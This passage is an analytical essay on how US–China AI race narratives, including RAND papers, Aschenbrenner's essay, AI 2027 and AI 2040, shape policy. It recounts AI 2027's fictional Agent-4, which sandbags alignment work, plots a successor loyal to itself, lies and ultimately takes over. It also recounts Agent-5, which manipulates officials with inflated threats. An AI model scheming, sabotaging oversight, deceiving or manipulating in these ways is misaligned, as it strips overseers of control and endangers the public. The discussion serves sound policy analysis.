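The strategy has four parts. The government would invest in AI safety and in keeping people in control. It would develop ways to monitor AI progress at home and abroad, including the use of computing power, and to verify agreements. It would reform the security agencies, and it would help citizens and companies prepare for crises. Most of these would be useful whether or not China was racing, so a government could start on them at *p* = 0.1 or *p* = 0.5.

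In an earlier RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) try to make the race itself less important. They argue that an all-out race, driven by the belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain a lasting advantage, is a serious danger to American security. Drawing on ideas that stabilised the nuclear rivalry, they want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient. Wohlstetter's advice about bombers had a similar logic, since a country that can survive an attack has less reason to panic about the exact size of its rival's force. In the worked example, greater resilience would lower the +40 for matching a rival's sprint, because responding slowly would do less harm.

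Keeping options open is only a partial answer, because some options close while a government waits. If companies keep publishing powerful open-weight models, a later agreement to restrict them will achieve little. A country that builds as many data centres as possible in case it needs to sprint may also convince its rival that it has already started. Clark compares current American policy to spending everything on a faster engine and nothing on seat belts or brakes. He works for a company that sells AI, but RAND's list supports his complaint, since much of what RAND recommends does not yet exist.

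Agencies should start building systems to monitor foreign computing power early, because these could take years to build and cannot be improvised in a crisis. By the time the Corona satellite programme recovered its first film, American agencies had already made their worst forecasts of the Soviet missile force.

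## How stories of AI takeover use the two comparisons

Writers of AI takeover stories have to explain why clever people keep building the systems after seeing signs of danger. The explanation is usually a race, in which safety researchers want to stop but somebody points out that a rival is close behind, so the work continues. The rival is often China, because a US president could make all American companies stop but not Chinese ones.

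### Aschenbrenner and the value of a lead

In his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028, probably through contracts and joint ventures with the leading companies. He expected superintelligence to follow soon after. Katzke and Futerman quote his claim that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't", and cite the essay as an example of the view that the United States should build superintelligence through something like a Manhattan Project.

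Aschenbrenner uses the Manhattan Project partly as a lesson in secrecy. In 1940 Enrico Fermi found that graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor without absorbing too many of them, and Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish the result. The German physicist Walther Bothe then measured graphite's absorption incorrectly and had no American figure to check against, so Germany relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Aschenbrenner presents relying on heavy water as the mistake that doomed the German bomb project, and he wants AI companies to guard their methods as closely as Fermi's result was guarded.

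The example supports keeping some results secret, but it overstates how much secrecy did to prevent a German bomb. Germany had no design for a bomb, and in 1942 its officials judged that building one would take too long to affect the war. A correct figure for graphite's neutron absorption might have given Germany a reactor sooner, but probably not a bomb.

Aschenbrenner also compares the step from AGI to superintelligence with the step from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb, which was about a thousand times more powerful and came only seven years later. He uses this comparison to argue that reaching superintelligence could matter as much as reaching AGI.

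He expected China's government to recognize the importance of AGI and then make an enormous effort to develop it, helped by stolen American secrets and China's ability to build power stations quickly. He did not claim that China was already making that effort. He was therefore predicting a race, which is harder to check than a claim about a race already under way.

He argues that a lead helps safety because it gives a country time to be careful. A country two years ahead could stop for six months to repair a dangerous system and still finish first, but a two-month lead would be too short for that. The argument is reasonable, but it holds only if the people in charge are willing to give up part of their lead.

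### The race in *AI 2027*

That willingness fails in one ending of the best-known takeover story, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, month by month. It never mentions the Manhattan Project, although the Pentagon's contract with OpenBrain has the same DX priority rating that the USCC recommended for the AGI programme it proposed.

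AI 2027 takes its nuclear references from the Cold War. By August 2027 in the story, AI systems are doing most of OpenBrain's research, and the mood among the officials who know about it is "as grim as during the worst part of the Cold War". The officials worry that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, and diplomats consider old nuclear treaties as a starting point for an agreement on AI. The story also uses the phrase "AI gap", in quotation marks, when describing China's fear of falling further behind. The phrase sounds like an echo of the missile gap, but the gap in the story is real.

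*AI 2027* tells readers far more about China than American officials knew about the Soviet Union in 1957. China begins to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026, when its leading company, DeepCent, is about six months behind the American company OpenBrain. China sends more than 80 per cent of its new chips to a closed zone beside a nuclear power station, and in February 2027 its spies steal OpenBrain's Agent-2 model. The narrator presents all this as fact, so readers have no reason to doubt that the race is real.

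By December 2026, readers could compare the first part of *AI 2027* with real events. Its forecast of a six-month gap between American and Chinese AI was close to the estimates from Epoch AI and CAISI, but there was still no public sign that Beijing had pooled the country's chips. *AI 2027* was therefore roughly right about what Chinese developers could do and, on the public evidence, wrong or early about what the Chinese government would do. American analysts made a similar mistake about Soviet missiles. China could still pool its chips, and a forecast published in April 2025 should be allowed some error on dates.

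### The vote on Agent-4

The story splits at a decision in October 2027. OpenBrain has a new model, Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human and secretly plans to make its successor loyal to itself. The safety team has found that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment tasks, as if they had been sabotaging the work. Tools for reading the model's internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover when it has no reason to.

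The team asks a committee of company and government representatives to stop using Agent-4. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. They argue that a slowdown would give up the American lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a treaty at the last minute. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one version of the story and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

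Nobody in the story asks how anyone arrived at the two-month figure. The decision is worth retelling twice, first with that figure right and then with it badly wrong.

If the estimate is right, the committee could halt work for some weeks and stay ahead, but probably not for long enough to rebuild OpenBrain's models. DeepCent works at about half OpenBrain's pace in August, mainly because it has fewer chips. At that pace, it would need roughly four months to cover the distance that OpenBrain had covered in two.

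In the version where the committee slows down, researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them in contradictory lies and shut the model down. They replace it with a weaker one whose reasoning they can read. By December the American lead has gone. The president has meanwhile arranged for OpenBrain to get most of the computing power of five American competitors, which raises its share of the world total from 20 to 50 per cent. DeepCent has about 10 per cent, and by February 2028 OpenBrain is ahead again. The White House sketched this plan in August, before the vote, so the committee had a way to make up the time lost in a pause, even with a close rival.

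If the estimate is badly inflated, the case for continuing mostly disappears. Suppose DeepCent is a year behind. American analysts know that it stole Agent-2 and has a huge supply of electricity, but they can't see inside the closed zone, so they assume that it uses the stolen model as effectively as OpenBrain would. In fact its engineers are still struggling to make old, smuggled and Chinese chips work together. The analysts have mistaken what DeepCent could achieve for what it has achieved, as their predecessors did with Soviet missiles. The committee could stop for months, bring in outside experts and still be ahead when it resumed.

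| | DeepCent is two months behind | DeepCent is a year behind |
|---|---|---|
| **The committee continues** | Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to itself, and humans lose control | The same happens, with no close rival to excuse the risk |
| **The committee stops** | The lead disappears within months unless OpenBrain gets more chips or the two governments reach a deal | Researchers have most of a year to investigate and rebuild |

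The estimate of how close DeepCent is changes how much there is to lose by stopping, but Agent-4 is misaligned either way. An inflated estimate could still decide the vote. As in Katzke and Futerman's example, a cautious government may accept a risk of losing control if it thinks a Chinese system is the more likely outcome.

The committee could estimate accurately how far behind China is and still be wrong about what China stands to win. OpenBrain's leaders fear that a pause could give China control over the future. But in both endings, DeepCent's model becomes misaligned and betrays the Chinese government. China's leaders never have a superintelligence that obeys them, so they could not have used one to rule the world. AI 2027 assumes this misalignment, and the assumption might be false in reality, but it follows from the same doubts about alignment that the safety team raised about Agent-4.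 If DeepCent is close behind with an equally dangerous system, a pause by OpenBrain alone is not enough, and Americans also need China to stop.

Better intelligence might not have changed the vote. In the version where the committee continues, DeepCent has fallen three months behind by November. China's leader, frightened by evidence of misalignment, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" He agrees with them, although the reason for continuing in October was that DeepCent was close behind. The scientists at Los Alamos also carried on after their original reason had gone. Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead gives room for safety holds only if leaders are willing to pause when they are ahead.

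### *AI 2040: Plan A*

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* reports the authors' odds for the plan as 3 to 15 per cent.

In *Introducing Plan A*, alarming AI models convince the US government that it is losing control. Analysts insist that China would gain a dangerous advantage if the United States slowed down alone, the same fear that wins the vote in *AI 2027*. The president therefore proposes that both countries regulate AI together. China agrees because it has similar worries and, since it is losing the race, would benefit from an enforced tie. The story has America make only good decisions, but it requires every other country to behave believably, including by trying to cheat.

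The post's main nuclear comparison is with arms control. The START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but both countries stopped fully observing New START in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine, and it expired in 2026. The post takes this as a warning that an AI agreement may not last, so the countries that sign one should use the time it gives them to make AI safe within a decade or two. The plan also borrows from nuclear deterrence. According to a comment on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, *AI 2040* has a section on "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". Each country would keep its newest computers where the other could reach them, so breaking the agreement would put those computers at risk.

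Plan A handles uncertainty about a rival better than the missile-gap forecasts did. It assumes that China hides as many chips as it can, about 1.5 per cent of its total, and uses them for the most dangerous military AI possible. It calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. The number of chips China could hide limits this worst case. The result is only as reliable as the estimate of that number, but inspectors could test the estimate and revise it.

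The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, has also questioned the assumption that slowing down would hand China the lead. He argued in a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so a slower United States would also slow China. If so, the committee in *AI 2027* would have overestimated how much of its lead the United States would lose by pausing, even with a correct figure for the gap, at least while DeepCent could still copy or steal from OpenBrain.

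### Whether the stories create the race

Late in the racing version of *AI 2027*, warnings about a rival come true because people believe them. OpenBrain's Agent-5 persuades the US military that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, and Chinese models tell Beijing the same about the United States. Each country hands more of its army and industry to AI systems to keep up, and soon both have the weapons they were warned about. The US Air Force had an interest in high estimates of Soviet missiles, but in this story the AI advisers that exaggerate the threat also gain power from the response.

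The stories themselves could help start a race. An American official who reads that China will sprint to superintelligence might support an American sprint to get there first. Chinese officials would then notice the American programme and start their own. Gwern's *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* argues that people who call for a race may create the one they wanted to avoid. Rendall and colleagues worry that the mere possibility of a decisive advantage could set off an arms race, whether or not the advantage is real, which there are good reasons to doubt.

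The charge is strongest against writers who recommend racing. Katzke and Futerman point out that arguments for an American superintelligence project give China and Russia a clear reason to fear for their security. They cite Dario Amodei's hope that democracies could use AI to gain lasting "robust military superiority". He calls this an "eternal 1991", but people in Moscow remember 1991 as the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Aschenbrenner's talk of complete dominance is open to the same objection.

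Kokotajlo and colleagues have a better defence. They write that *AI 2027* is a forecast, that they do not endorse many of the choices in either ending, and that they think slowing down is better than racing. They wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and say they were not aiming for any particular ending. In the racing version, the AI kills nearly everyone in 2030, so an official who took the story seriously would have more reason to slow down than to speed up.

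That defence answers the accusation that they are promoting a race, but a forecast can affect readers in ways its author didn't intend. A reader who thinks alignment will probably work could reject the ending, and with it the warning, but still accept the premise of a race, in which China nationalises its AI companies and steals American models.

Plan A also needs political leaders to accept that there is a race to superintelligence with China, as a reader points out in a comment under the AI Futures Project's announcement. The commenter thinks most politicians see AI and China as separate issues. Someone may therefore have to convince the president that the race exists to get the treaty, and that belief could also lead to a sprint. The danger is visible in the story's 2028 election, where the competing proposals include fighting China with a US-led coalition, according to SmarterX's *The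 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040*.

There is little evidence that the stories have alarmed China. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* examined articles, videos and posts, mostly from the first few days after publication in April 2025. Many left out DeepCent and the race with the United States. That counts against an immediate effect on public opinion in China, but it does not show what Chinese officials read or thought.

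Planning exercises can spread the same premise to a smaller audience. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes six sessions in which participants advised an imaginary president. Each began with US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Governments should rehearse for that possibility, but they should also rehearse for such a report being false. Otherwise, participants get no practice in discovering that there is no Chinese sprint. *AI 2027* would also benefit from a branch in which a reported sprint turns out not to exist, and it invites readers to write their own.

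### What officials have read

The stories have reached people in power. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, and Hamamoto reports that Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that *AI 2027* had spread much further than expected and that the group thought it had helped the debate. Aschenbrenner's essay appears in the notes of *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the United States could protect a superintelligence project from China. The same notes link to the USCC's 2024 report and to a social media post by Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter.

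None of this shows that a story changed a decision. Vance could have read *AI 2027* and rejected it, or concluded that the United States should hurry. The USCC called for a programme like the Manhattan Project five months after Aschenbrenner's essay appeared, but that does not prove the essay prompted the call. In December 2024 Katzke and Futerman thought that the idea of such a project was gaining influence in American politics but had not yet significantly affected military or industrial policy.

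The belief in a Chinese sprint is also older than any of these texts. Sam Altman warned American officials of one seven years before *Situational Awareness* appeared. The stories may have made the belief more vivid and given it dates and numbers. Better evidence of their influence would be a memo, vote or budget request in which an official relied on one of them, along with some reason to think the official would otherwise have acted differently.
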